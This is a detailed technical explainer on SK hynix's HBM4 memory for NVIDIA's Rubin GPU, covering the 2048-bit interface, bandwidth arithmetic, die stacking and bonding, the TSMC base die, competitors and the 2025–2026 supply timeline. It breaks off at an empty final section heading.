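# SK hynix HBM4: the high-bandwidth memory for NVIDIA's Rubin

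## What is HBM4, and what does its 2048-bit interface change?

HBM4 is the sixth generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Its three makers are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. NVIDIA uses it in the Rubin GPU, the AI processor that comes after its Blackwell line. SK hynix (2025) announced on 12 September 2025 that it had finished developing HBM4 and was ready to mass-produce it, which it called a world first.

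The biggest technical change in HBM4 is the width of the interface, the number of data wires between one memory stack and the processor. HBM4 has 2,048 of these wires, double the 1,024 used since the first HBM in 2013. Each wire carries one bit at a time, which is why the interface is called 2048-bit.

### Inside an HBM stack

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory in nearly every computer. It holds each bit as a small electric charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh its cells by reading and rewriting them many times a second.

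An ordinary server carries its DRAM on modules that plug into the main circuit board, some centimetres from the processor. HBM makers instead grind the DRAM dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) thin and stack them on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the DRAM dies and the processor. A 12-high stack has twelve DRAM dies. Copper-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and signals up and down the stack, and tiny metal bumps connect each die to the next. An SK hynix HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 TSVs and is 0.775 millimetres high, according to *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's write-up of the company's talk at a chip-design conference.

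The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that HBM needs an interposer because neither a circuit board nor an ordinary chip package can fit its wires densely enough. A stack of HBM3E, the fifth generation, already had over a thousand wires running to the processor, plus more for power and control. The stacks also have to sit right against the processor's edge, because short wires save time and energy. Only two of the four edges are free for memory, as the processor needs the other two for its remaining connections. This leaves so little room that the makers build upwards.

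### Why AI processors need bandwidth

Capacity is how much data a memory holds, and bandwidth is how much it can move per second. A language model needs a lot of both. Its weights, the numbers set during training, fill most of the memory. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, as Patel and colleagues describe, the GPU reads the weights from HBM along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from processing the conversation so far. It then computes the next token, adds an entry to the cache and repeats the process.

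Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, contrast this with the earlier phase, when the model takes in the user's prompt. The processor can then work on all the tokens at once, and arithmetic is often the limit. In the writing phase, the model must finish each token before starting the next, and the processor spends its time waiting for memory. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing for years. By their figures, NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

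Rubin's own numbers make the point concrete. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM4 per GPU, with a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. Reading the whole memory once therefore takes

288 GB ÷ 19,200 GB/s = 0.015 seconds, or 15 milliseconds,

which allows about 67 full read-throughs a second. If a model filled the entire memory and used every weight for every token, it could not write more than 67 tokens a second for a single user, however fast the arithmetic.

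Operators can get around this limit by grouping many users' requests into a batch, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each user. Many recent models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token needs only some of the weights. Still, 67 is a ceiling, because real systems often fall well short of their rated bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured four NVIDIA GPUs running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user at a time. The H100, a processor from the generation before Blackwell, reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached about 81%. A model large enough to fill a Rubin GPU would probably come closer to the peak, since fixed delays would take up less of each step.

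Memory capacity separately limits how many conversations the GPUs can serve at once. DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model, has 670 GB of weights, and *BOOST* (2026) puts its cache at 1 GB per user for a conversation of about 32,000 tokens. The weights alone would need three Rubin GPUs, which would have 194 GB left for caches, enough for fewer than 200 such conversations at a time.

### Working out the bandwidth

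The bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers:

**stack bandwidth = number of data wires × pin speed ÷ 8**

Pin speed is how much data one wire carries, in gigabits per second (Gbps). Multiplying it by the number of data wires and dividing by 8, to convert bits to bytes, gives the total bandwidth. Ma and Patterson list a top pin speed of 9.8 Gbps for HBM3E, which gives 1,024 × 9.8 ÷ 8 = 1,254 GB/s, or 1.25 TB/s. At the industry-standard 8 Gbps, HBM4 reaches 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or 2.05 TB/s.

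SK hynix announced a higher operating speed, more than 10 Gbps, in a September 2025 release, which the hardware news site Wccftech reprinted. At 10 Gbps per pin, the bandwidth of the 2048-bit interface works out to 2.56 TB/s.

| | Data wires | Pin speed | Stack bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, top listed speed | 1,024 | 9.8 Gbps | 1.25 TB/s |
| HBM4, industry standard | 2,048 | 8 Gbps | 2.05 TB/s |
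| HBM4, SK hynix's announced speed | 2,048 | 10 Gbps | 2.56 TB/s |

At the standard's speed, each HBM4 wire is slower than the fastest HBM3E wire. The stack still moves 63% more data per second, entirely because its interface is wider.

### The standard of April 2025

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard, JESD270-4, in April 2025. Memory makers and their customers wrote it, and Barry Wagner, who chaired the HBM subcommittee, was a marketing director at NVIDIA. The 8 Gbps figure came fairly late. In July 2024 the committee had agreed on speeds only up to 6.4 Gbps and was still discussing higher ones, according to I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations*. At 6.4 Gbps a stack would have reached 1.64 TB/s.

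JEDEC divides the 2,048 data wires into 32 channels, twice as many as in HBM3. A channel is a section of the memory that the processor can address independently, so one channel can be reading while another is writing. Each channel has 64 data wires, split into two pseudo-channels of 32 that transfer data separately. More channels let the memory handle more requests at once, and without them the extra wires would be of little use.

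The HBM4 standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies. Each die holds 24 or 32 gigabits (3 or 4 GB), so a stack's capacity ranges from 12 to 64 GB.

The standard also lets each manufacturer choose among several supply voltages: 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 or 0.9 volts for the circuits that drive the data wires (VDDQ), and 1.0 or 1.05 volts for the memory core (VDDC). Samsung lowered the voltage of its data circuits from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4, according to a Samsung conference paper cited in *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026).

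A chip designer can build one memory controller, the circuit that turns the processor's requests into DRAM commands, to work with both HBM3 and HBM4. But HBM4's larger footprint requires a different interposer, so the stacks are not interchangeable.

### The memory of a Rubin GPU

Each Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) describes the stack for this platform as 36 GB and 12 DRAM dies high, which works out to 3 GB per die and 288 GB per GPU. NVIDIA sells the GPUs in a rack-sized system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs. That makes 576 stacks, 6,912 DRAM dies and 20.7 TB of HBM4 per rack.

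Rubin's bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s is 2.4 TB/s for each of its eight stacks. With a 2048-bit interface, that means a pin speed of about 9.4 Gbps, above the standard's 8 Gbps but below the 10 Gbps that SK hynix announced. NVIDIA earlier published 22 TB/s for the same GPU, and older descriptions of Rubin still use that figure. For the whole rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA rounds the total from 1,382 TB/s to 1,400 TB/s.

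### Why the industry widened the interface

HBM4 could also have reached 2.05 TB/s by keeping the 1,024 wires and running each at 16 Gbps. But a bit occupies its wire for 125 trillionths of a second at 8 Gbps, and for only half as long at 16 Gbps. Any echo, interference or timing error would then take up twice as large a share of the time the receiver has to tell a one from a zero.

HBM was designed to avoid that problem. *HBM4 in Development, Organizers Eyeing Even Wider 2048-Bit Interface* (Shilov, 2023) calls it a "wide-but-slow" technology because it uses very many wires at a modest speed. Over ten years, the speed per wire had risen from 1 Gbps to about 9, and HBM was approaching the signal and energy problems of graphics memory, which has fewer and faster wires. Dan Kochpatcharin of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC told a conference in 2023 that "instead of doubling the speed, they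 doubled the [interface] pins".

Energy use gives limited support to that choice. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models HBM4 by updating a power model of HBM3E with the new interface, speeds and voltages. In this model, raising the pin speed from 4.8 to 8 Gbps increases the energy for reading one bit from 6.24 to 6.73 picojoules, or about 8%. The model does not cover speeds close to 16 Gbps.

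In the same model, HBM4 at 8 Gbps uses almost exactly as much energy per bit as HBM3E at 6.4 Gbps, or up to 6% less at the lower permitted voltages. SK hynix advertises an improvement in power efficiency of more than 40%. The model doesn't account for SK hynix's own chip designs or manufacturing, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. But if the model is roughly right, the wider interface and lower voltages explain only a small part of the company's figure, and the rest would have to come from how SK hynix designs and makes the stack.

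### What the width costs

The 2,048 data wires are only part of the wiring. *RoMe* (2025), a proposal for a redesigned memory interface, lists 120 pins per HBM4 channel, of which 64 carry data. The 32 channels therefore need 3,840 pins, not counting the power supply. Shilov put the number of bumps under an HBM3 stack at around 3,982. ServeTheHome gives 16,148 for SK hynix's HBM4, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of bump.

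Vertical wiring also takes up silicon that could have held data. Patel and colleagues report that two older SK hynix products, ordinary DDR4 memory and HBM3, stored 0.296 and 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, respectively. HBM3 stored less largely because of the room its TSVs need. HBM4 adds many more TSVs. Samsung's version has four times as many as its predecessor, and Ahmad and colleagues note that Samsung made room for them by moving to a newer DRAM process with smaller cells.

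The stack grew when the number of wires doubled, though in 2023 the organisers still hoped to avoid this. SK hynix's slides show the footprint growing from 10 × 11 mm to either 12.4 × 11 or 12.8 × 11 mm (both figures appear), an increase of roughly a quarter.

Packing more wires into a small space also increases interference between them. Signal Integrity Journal, summarising work from a 2025 engineering conference, lists crosstalk and signal loss in the interposer among the difficulties of the doubled interface. Timing is also harder, because signals from different dies and channels arrive at slightly different times and there are now 32 channels to align. Samsung added a circuit that measures and corrects the delay of each channel separately, and Ahmad and colleagues report that this correction alone raised its pin speed from 7.8 to 9.4 Gbps. Without a correction of this kind, slower pins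 could cancel part of the bandwidth gained from the wider interface.

The interface also takes up space on the processor, which needs a block of circuitry to drive the wires of each stack. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) estimates that each block measures 8 × 2.5 mm. If NVIDIA's circuits are about that size, the blocks for Rubin's eight stacks take up about 160 square millimetres of processor silicon and 64 mm of its edge.

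Yogananda and Li simulated a way to free some of the edge that each stack occupies. They moved the memory controller into the base die and replaced the wide interface with 1,024 wires at 32 Gbps each. This freed 61% of the edge at the same bandwidth, but added 20 to 23 nanoseconds to each memory access. With a link as efficient as those measured so far, the hottest DRAM die in a 16-high stack warmed from 85 to 89.5 °C. With a link that used half the energy, the stack ran cooler than it did with the wide interface. The case for using 2,048 slower wires therefore depends partly on how efficient faster links become.

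JEDEC is working on a narrower variant, SPHBM4, which uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4 but a different base die with fewer pins. It can be mounted on an ordinary organic package substrate, whose wiring is too coarse for the full 2048-bit interface.

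## How does SK hynix build HBM4, and how do Samsung and Micron differ?

SK hynix builds a 12-high HBM4 stack from twelve DRAM dies, which it makes itself, and a base die, which it buys from TSMC. Samsung and Micron sell stacks of the same height and capacity, but they made different choices about which generation of DRAM to use and who makes the base die.

### The DRAM dies

SK hynix makes the DRAM dies for its 36 GB HBM4 stack on its 1b process, the fifth generation of 10-nanometre-class DRAM manufacturing. It uses a newer process, 1c, in server memory modules and in its samples of HBM4E, the next generation of HBM. For HBM4 it stayed with 1b and a bonding method it had already used. SK hynix said in September 2025 that this was "to minimize the risk in mass production".

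SK hynix forms the TSVs and adds the metal wiring on a full wafer of DRAM dies. It then grinds the wafer thin, finishes the back, cuts out the dies and tests them. An HBM DRAM die is typically 30 to 50 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025).

The top die can omit TSVs because there is no die above it to connect to. Micron's product page *High-bandwidth memory* describes a top die without TSVs, which Micron leaves thicker to stiffen the stack.

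### How Advanced MR-MUF joins the dies

SK hynix calls its bonding method mass reflow molded underfill, or MR-MUF. Reflow means melting solder so that it joins two metal surfaces, and underfill is the material that fills the gaps between the dies. HBM4 uses the "Advanced" version, which works as follows:

1. A machine places a DRAM die on the die below, lining up the solder bumps on its underside with the pads beneath them.
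2. A short burst of high heat fuses the bumps to the pads, which hold the new die in place. The machine repeats these two steps until the stack is complete.
3. The whole stack goes through one heating, which melts all the bumps and forms the final joints.
4. A liquid epoxy compound flows into the gaps between the dies and hardens.

The burst of heat in step 2 is meant to prevent warping. Silicon, copper and epoxy expand by different amounts when heated, and a die a few hundredths of a millimetre thick bends easily. If it bends, some of its bumps may not reach their pads. According to SK hynix, warping became a serious problem in 2023 with the 12-high version of HBM3, whose dies had to be 40% thinner than those of the 8-high version. The company responded by adding the heating step and using a new epoxy.

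The main alternative is to put a film between the dies and press each one down with heat as it joins the stack. SK hynix used this method until its second HBM generation and switched to MR-MUF in 2019. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Samsung and Micron used the film. Pressing keeps the bond steady but can damage the dies, and it takes longer than melting all the joints at once.

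The filler also affects cooling. Heat from the lower dies must pass through the dies above to reach the cooling plate, and the material in the gaps slows it down. SK hynix says its epoxy carries heat better than the film. It also says MR-MUF leaves room for up to four times as many dummy bumps, which carry heat but no signals. By its own figures, the first product with MR-MUF shed heat 36% better than its predecessor, and the epoxy in the Advanced version is 1.6 times better than the original. SK hynix (2025) again claimed better cooling when it shipped its first HBM4 samples in March of that year, but gave no number.

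ServeTheHome's live report of SK hynix's talk at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 contradicts what SK hynix and SemiAnalysis had written about heat and productivity. ServeTheHome reported that the film has better heat flow and higher productivity, while MR-MUF copes better with warping. It was typing during the talk and warned readers to expect typos, so it may have mixed up the two columns of a slide.

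### Why a tall stack is hard to make

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Suppose, as an invented example, that each added die succeeds 98% of the time and that a failure can't be repaired. The chance that all twelve succeed is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

Out of 100 stacks, about 22 would fail. Those 22 contain 264 DRAM dies and 22 base dies, nearly all of which worked before assembly. With sixteen dies, the success rate falls to 72%. For 90% of 12-high stacks to work, each die would need to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

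This is why manufacturers test so often. They test the dies before stacking to avoid wasting good dies in a stack with a faulty one. SK hynix then tests each finished stack before it goes to the packaging plant, where a bad stack could waste an expensive interposer.

### The 775-micron limit and hybrid bonding

JEDEC set the height of both 12-high and 16-high HBM4 at 775 microns, up from 720 in the previous generation. Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK hynix America, explained at Hot Chips that this matches the thickness of a standard logic wafer, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. Before the cooling plate goes on, the packaging company grinds the processor and the memory stacks down together to expose bare silicon, and a taller stack would stick out above the processor beside it.

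Every extra die therefore makes the others thinner. A 12-high stack has thirteen dies including the base, which leaves an average of 60 microns for each die and its gap, while a 16-high stack leaves 46. Lee put the DRAM dies of the 16-high version at around 50 microns, with gaps half as large as in the 12-high version. The 50 must be rounded, since sixteen dies of exactly that thickness would total 800 microns, more than the height of the whole stack. Lee said the main manufacturing challenge of the 16-high stack was filling such narrow gaps while keeping the dies flat. In August 2026, the 12-high version was in mass production and the 16-high version was in customer tests.

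Hybrid bonding would remove the gaps between dies. The manufacturer polishes the faces of two dies, places one on the other at room temperature and heats them to more than 200 °C. The copper contacts on the two faces then bond directly to each other, as does the glass-like insulation around them, without solder or filler. If the stack's height is fixed, the saved space allows thicker dies or more of them. The copper contacts can also sit less than 18 microns apart, which isn't possible with MR-MUF.

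Lee said that SK hynix does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, so it would arrive with the next generation, HBM5, at the earliest. This is partly because the need has become less urgent. JEDEC raised the stack height limit by 55 microns to 775, which gave the older method more room, and the industry is discussing a further rise to between 825 and 900 microns for 20-high stacks. SK hynix presents hybrid bonding as the method for stacks of 20 dies or more. At 775 microns, a 20-high stack would leave only 37 microns for each die and its gap.

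SK hynix has also changed what it says about heat. In 2024 its head of packaging development, Lee Gyu-je, said in Asia Business Daily's *Diverse Next-Generation Packaging Needed to Maintain HBM Leadership* that the narrower gap between dies made heat a problem still to solve. The 2026 slides instead show hybrid bonding with lower thermal resistance than MR-MUF. Samsung also claims a reduction in thermal resistance, of 20%, according to Im and Jeong (2026). Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025 but didn't mention it when it announced its commercial product nine months later.

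SK hynix's purchases suggest that it is still at an early stage with hybrid bonding. According to unnamed industry sources cited by Tom's Hardware, it placed its first order for mass-production equipment around March 2026, for a single system worth about 20 billion won ($15 million). Its HBM4E samples still use Advanced MR-MUF, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix ships 12-high HBM4E samples to customers* (2026).

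### The base die and the agreement with TSMC

Besides relaying commands and data between the processor and the DRAM dies, the base die distributes power and contains circuits for testing the stack.

Up to HBM3E, SK hynix made the base die on its own DRAM production lines. A DRAM process is good at making dense memory cells that hold their charge, but its transistors are slower than those of a logic process, and it has fewer layers of wiring. Foundries such as TSMC build transistors with a raised fin, which switch faster and leak less current than the flat ones in a DRAM process. These differences matter more in HBM4 because its interface is twice as wide. Tom's Hardware called it "close to impossible" to route the wiring of an HBM4 base die in a DRAM process, though Micron makes its HBM4 base die in-house.

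SK hynix (2024) announced on 18 April that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with TSMC. It covers three things:

- The companies would first work on the performance of the base die, which SK hynix planned to move to TSMC's logic process from HBM4 onwards.
- They would adapt SK hynix's memory to CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its HBM on an interposer.
- They would respond together to requests from customers they share.

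SK hynix expected mass production to begin in 2026. The announcement included no prices, volumes or exclusivity terms and did not specify which TSMC process the base die would use.

Later company pages narrow that down but do not settle it. In 2025 TSMC listed HBM4 base dies on two processes, N12 (12-nanometre class) and N3 (3-nanometre class), but did not say which customer used which. In its report on a TSMC event in April 2026, SK hynix (2026) quoted the label on its HBM4 display, "Powered by base die in TSMC advanced logic", which does not name the process. The N12 identification comes from outside the two companies. Ahmad and colleagues give N12, and TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) cites the Korean newspaper Herald Business for a 12-nanometre-class process.

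If that is right, SK hynix took the cheaper option. In 2024 TSMC was offering a 12-nanometre and a 5-nanometre base die. A TSMC director called the 12-nanometre die "cost effective" and said the 5-nanometre die could hold more logic "with much lower power" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory on its 12nm*, 2024).

Even the 12-nanometre process should give SK hynix faster circuits that use less power than those it could make on a DRAM line. The smaller transistors also leave room for extra functions, which SK hynix wants to use for versions designed around a particular customer. Samsung proposes moving the memory controller from the GPU into the base die in future products. It says the controller takes up 5 to 10% of a GPU's area and estimates that moving it could improve performance by 10 to 20%, according to Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,'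 while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026).

In return, SK hynix pays more and depends on a supplier. Herald Business estimates that a TSMC base die could cost three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's 1b DRAM dies. On that estimate, the base die would make up 20 to 25% of the silicon cost of a 12-high stack. SK hynix can't easily pass on a cost increase, because it sells much of its HBM under long-term contracts. Herald Business also reported that the company was considering Intel as a second supplier of base dies for HBM4E. SK hynix replied that it was difficult to confirm details of its roadmap and that "some of the reports are not true", without saying which.

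### How Samsung and Micron differ

Samsung took the most ambitious route. Samsung (2026) announced in February that its HBM4 combined 1c DRAM with a 4-nanometre base die. It makes both in its own factories, since it is a foundry as well as a memory maker. It reported a steady pin speed of 11.7 Gbps and a maximum of 13 Gbps.

Micron stayed closest to the older approach. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe HBM4 with 1-beta DRAM, Micron's counterpart to 1b, and an in-house base die, and report pin speeds above 11 Gbps in customer samples. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) confirm that Micron designs and makes both the DRAM and base dies itself. Some press comparisons, such as Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Does It Again... 'World's First' Mass Production of HBM4*, wrongly list TSMC as the maker of Micron's HBM4 base die. Micron plans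 to move to TSMC only for HBM4E.

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM process | 1b | 1c | 1-beta |
| Base die | TSMC, reportedly 12 nm | Own foundry, 4 nm | Own factory |
| Announced pin speed | Over 10 Gbps | 11.7 Gbps, up to 13 | Over 11 Gbps |
| Claimed efficiency gain over the previous generation | Over 40% | 40% | 20% |

The speeds and efficiency gains are the companies' own figures, and the three did not measure them under a common test.

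SK hynix risks falling short on speed. Its proven DRAM process and 12-nanometre base die should be easier to produce in volume, but they leave less room for higher speeds if a customer asks for them. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026) reports that NVIDIA raised its requirement for Rubin to above 11 Gbps in the third quarter of 2025, so the 10 Gbps that SK hynix had announced that September was no longer clearly enough.

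Samsung's HBM4 has more speed headroom. At the 2026 ISSCC chip conference, the company showed it running at 11 Gbps with a core voltage below 1 volt. Ahmad and colleagues had not seen a comparable demonstration from either rival, though they considered SK hynix's product more reliable and stable. Samsung's risks are yield and cost. It skipped the 1b process, going from 1a to 1c, and had trouble with 1c throughout 2025. Its 4-nanometre base die also costs more than either rival's, even with the discount Samsung's foundry can offer its memory business.

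The 4-nanometre die may help Samsung recover some of that yield. Ahmad and colleagues describe a test circuit in the die that engineers can program to imitate real memory traffic at full speed. The HBM3E base die had room for only a few fixed test patterns. Better tests help engineers find weak stacks earlier and identify what caused the faults.

Micron avoids paying a foundry, but has to reach the necessary speed with its own process. In 2025 there were rumours, which TrendForce traced to Korean press reports, that its HBM4 could reach only 8 Gbps. Micron responded with its figure of more than 11 Gbps. It has also only delayed the change of manufacturer, since it will move to TSMC for HBM4E. By then, SK hynix will already have made a full generation with a foundry base die.

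### SK hynix's efficiency and performance claims

In September 2025 SK hynix said that HBM4 was more than 40% more power-efficient and that it expected the memory to improve "AI service performance by up to 69%" in customers' systems. It did not specify the pin speed, voltage, temperature or stack height behind the efficiency figure, or whether that figure covered the whole stack or only the data circuits. For the performance figure, it did not identify the AI model, the processor or the system used for comparison.

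Micron's 20% figure compares the energy per bit of 12-high HBM4 and 12-high HBM3E at similar speeds. SK hynix was less specific about its 40%. Measuring efficiency at each product's best operating point could produce a larger figure from similar hardware, so the 40% does not show that SK hynix's HBM4 uses less energy than Micron's.

A stack can use more power even if it is more efficient. If HBM4 moves 40% more data per unit of energy but twice as much data per second, its power at full speed rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4. Cooling therefore gets harder even if the 40% claim is accurate.

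The 69% gain is possible for some workloads. Doubling the bandwidth halves the time a processor spends waiting for memory and leaves the rest unchanged. To run 69% faster, a system must have spent about 82% of its time waiting for memory before the change. Writing long answers for a few users at a time can come close to that. Processing long prompts, which is usually limited by arithmetic, would gain much less.

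## What happened between the September 2025 announcement and volume supply?

SK hynix announced in September 2025 that it was ready to mass-produce HBM4, but it reportedly began mass-production shipments to NVIDIA only at the end of June 2026, more than nine months later. In between, NVIDIA reportedly asked for faster memory and raised its targets for the older Blackwell processors. It is harder to establish how much of the wait SK hynix caused, because much of the evidence comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

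| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | SK hynix ships its first 12-high samples | Company statement |
| Third quarter of 2025 | NVIDIA raises its required pin speed above 11 Gbps | Market research firm |
| 12 September 2025 | SK hynix finishes development and readies its production system | Company statement |
| April 2026 | SK hynix plans to cut its 2026 HBM4 volume by 20–30% | Press report |
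| End of June 2026 | Mass-production shipments to NVIDIA begin | Press report, unnamed sources |
| October 2026 | NVIDIA lowers Rubin's bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s | NVIDIA's specifications |
| 1 December 2026 | NVIDIA puts rack shipments at over 1,000 a month | Company statement |

### What SK hynix claimed

When SK hynix announced its samples in March 2025, it said it had shipped them ahead of schedule and that customers were about to start certification. Certification, also called qualification, is the testing a memory product must pass before a customer places volume orders. In a highlight at the top of the release, the company said mass production would start in the second half of 2025, after certification, but in the body it said only that it aimed to complete preparations for mass production by then.

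In September 2025, SK hynix said that it had completed development of HBM4 and that its mass-production system was ready. It named no customer, did not say that NVIDIA or anyone else had approved the product, and gave no shipment dates or volumes. Its "world's first" claim therefore referred to being ready to produce HBM4, not to supplying it in volume.

SK hynix had also raised the advertised speed. In March, it gave the samples' bandwidth as more than 2 TB/s, roughly what a stack reaches at the standard's 8 Gbps. By September, it advertised over 10 Gbps.

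### Why volume orders took longer

TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026), published on 8 January, gives two causes for the delay. First, NVIDIA raised the required pin speed to above 11 Gbps in the third quarter of 2025. All three makers had to change their designs and submit new samples, and they were still refining them in January. Second, strong demand for Blackwell led NVIDIA to raise its shipment targets for those processors, order more HBM3E for them and push back Rubin's production schedule. TrendForce expected HBM4 mass production to start late in the first quarter of 2026 or early in the second.

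The two causes partly offset each other for the memory makers, because the higher speed requirement gave them more work and Rubin's delay gave them more time to do it. The dates alone therefore can't show which of the two held up supply.

NVIDIA disputed the delay. In January 2026, its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the memory partners were "on track for production shipments in the second half of this year" and that this was the original plan (*Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay*). "This year" is therefore 2026, although the article's headline has 2025.

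The denial and TrendForce's account could both be right if the memory makers had first hoped to start well ahead of NVIDIA's own launch. NVIDIA had been promising Rubin for the second half of 2026 since March 2025, and TrendForce's "delayed" date for the memory was still earlier than that. Volume supply to NVIDIA was about six months late, though, measured against the highlight in SK hynix's March 2025 release.

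SK hynix also denied that it had fallen behind. The Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES had reported that the company was moving the start of HBM4 mass production from the end of the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter because NVIDIA had changed its plans for Rubin. According to Digital Today, SK hynix replied on an earnings call that HBM4 was on the schedule agreed with customers and that it was already mass-producing the volumes they had requested. Neither the schedule nor the volumes are public, so the reply is hard for outsiders to check. If NVIDIA had asked for a later date or a smaller quantity, SK hynix could have kept to the agreement and still shipped later than it once expected.

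### The cut in planned volume

In April 2026, TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news outlet ZDNet that SK hynix would ship 20–30% less HBM4 in 2026 than it had planned. ZDNet attributed the cut to Rubin's delay and said key components of the platform still needed work. SK hynix would use the freed capacity for HBM3E and server memory.

TrendForce had lowered its forecast of Rubin's share of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%, a fall of about a quarter. If total shipments stayed the same, a supplier with a constant share of Rubin's memory would have needed to make about a quarter less HBM4. Lower demand from NVIDIA is therefore enough to explain the size of the reported cut, without any problem specific to SK hynix.

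TrendForce listed obstacles for Rubin besides memory: a new generation of network chips, higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had said in January that the Rubin chips themselves were already in full production.

There is some evidence that SK hynix also had trouble. In June 2026 The Korea Times reported "minor setbacks" in qualification and said the company had to fine-tune its chip designs to meet NVIDIA's speed requirement. The newspaper did not give a source or say how much time the company lost. Its report is consistent with TrendForce's account of redesigns at all three makers.

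SK hynix began shipping HBM4 to NVIDIA at the end of June, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026), which cites a report in the Korean outlet The Bell based on industry sources. SK hynix was by then increasing its output, with a broader ramp due in September. Samsung had announced the start of volume sales for the same platform with its first-quarter results, so SK hynix was probably not the first to supply NVIDIA in volume, although it was the first to say it was ready.

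### Rubin's changing bandwidth

NVIDIA has published at least three bandwidths for the Rubin GPU. Spread over the GPU's eight stacks, each figure requires a different pin speed.

| Published | Bandwidth per GPU | Pin speed required |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gbps |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gbps |
| October 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gbps |

The earliest bandwidth figure, 13 TB/s, comes from the slides for a keynote by NVIDIA (2025). The slides list it among the specifications of a whole rack, but it must be the bandwidth of one GPU, since they list 576 TB/s for a Blackwell rack. Eight stacks at 6.4 Gbps, the top speed in JEDEC's 2024 draft, would reach 13.1 TB/s, so NVIDIA may have based its first figure on that draft.

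By the CES trade show in January 2026, the bandwidth target was about 22 TB/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributes the increase to competition with AMD, whose MI455X processor was due to reach 19.6 TB/s. A 10% increase fits a starting target of around 20 TB/s, since the rise from 13 TB/s would be about 70%. TweakTown also reports that NVIDIA had asked its suppliers for 9 Gbps and later for 10 to 11 Gbps.

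The explanation itself is plausible. AMD planned 432 GB of HBM4 for its new generation, in twelve 36 GB stacks, which would need only about 6.4 Gbps per pin to reach 19.6 TB/s. With eight stacks, NVIDIA would have to run each stack much faster to beat that.

In October 2026, NVIDIA "quietly" lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s on its specification sheet (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). The bandwidth of a full rack went from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s. An NVIDIA representative later told Wccftech that the old numbers had been preliminary targets, and that the new ones were what the system could sustain in volume production. The representative added that outside benchmarks had used the production specifications all along (TecStudio, 2026, *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin*).

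At the 10 Gbps that SK hynix had announced, eight stacks deliver 20.5 TB/s, which is too little for the January target but more than enough for the October one. SK hynix had said "over 10", so its stacks may well have been able to run at 10.7 Gbps, but it had not publicly promised that speed.

For a model that fills the GPU's memory and uses every weight for every token, the revision lowers the maximum speed for a single user from 76 tokens a second to 67.

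The total memory bandwidth of the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller system with eight Rubin GPUs, fell further, by 26% from 176 to 130 TB/s. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) lists its memory as 2 TB instead of 2.3 TB. With eight stacks per GPU, 130 TB/s requires a pin speed of only 7.9 Gbps, about the industry standard. But 2 TB is also close to the capacity of seven stacks per GPU, which would require 9.1 Gbps. The published totals don't show whether each GPU has seven or eight stacks.

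### Why NVIDIA may have lowered it

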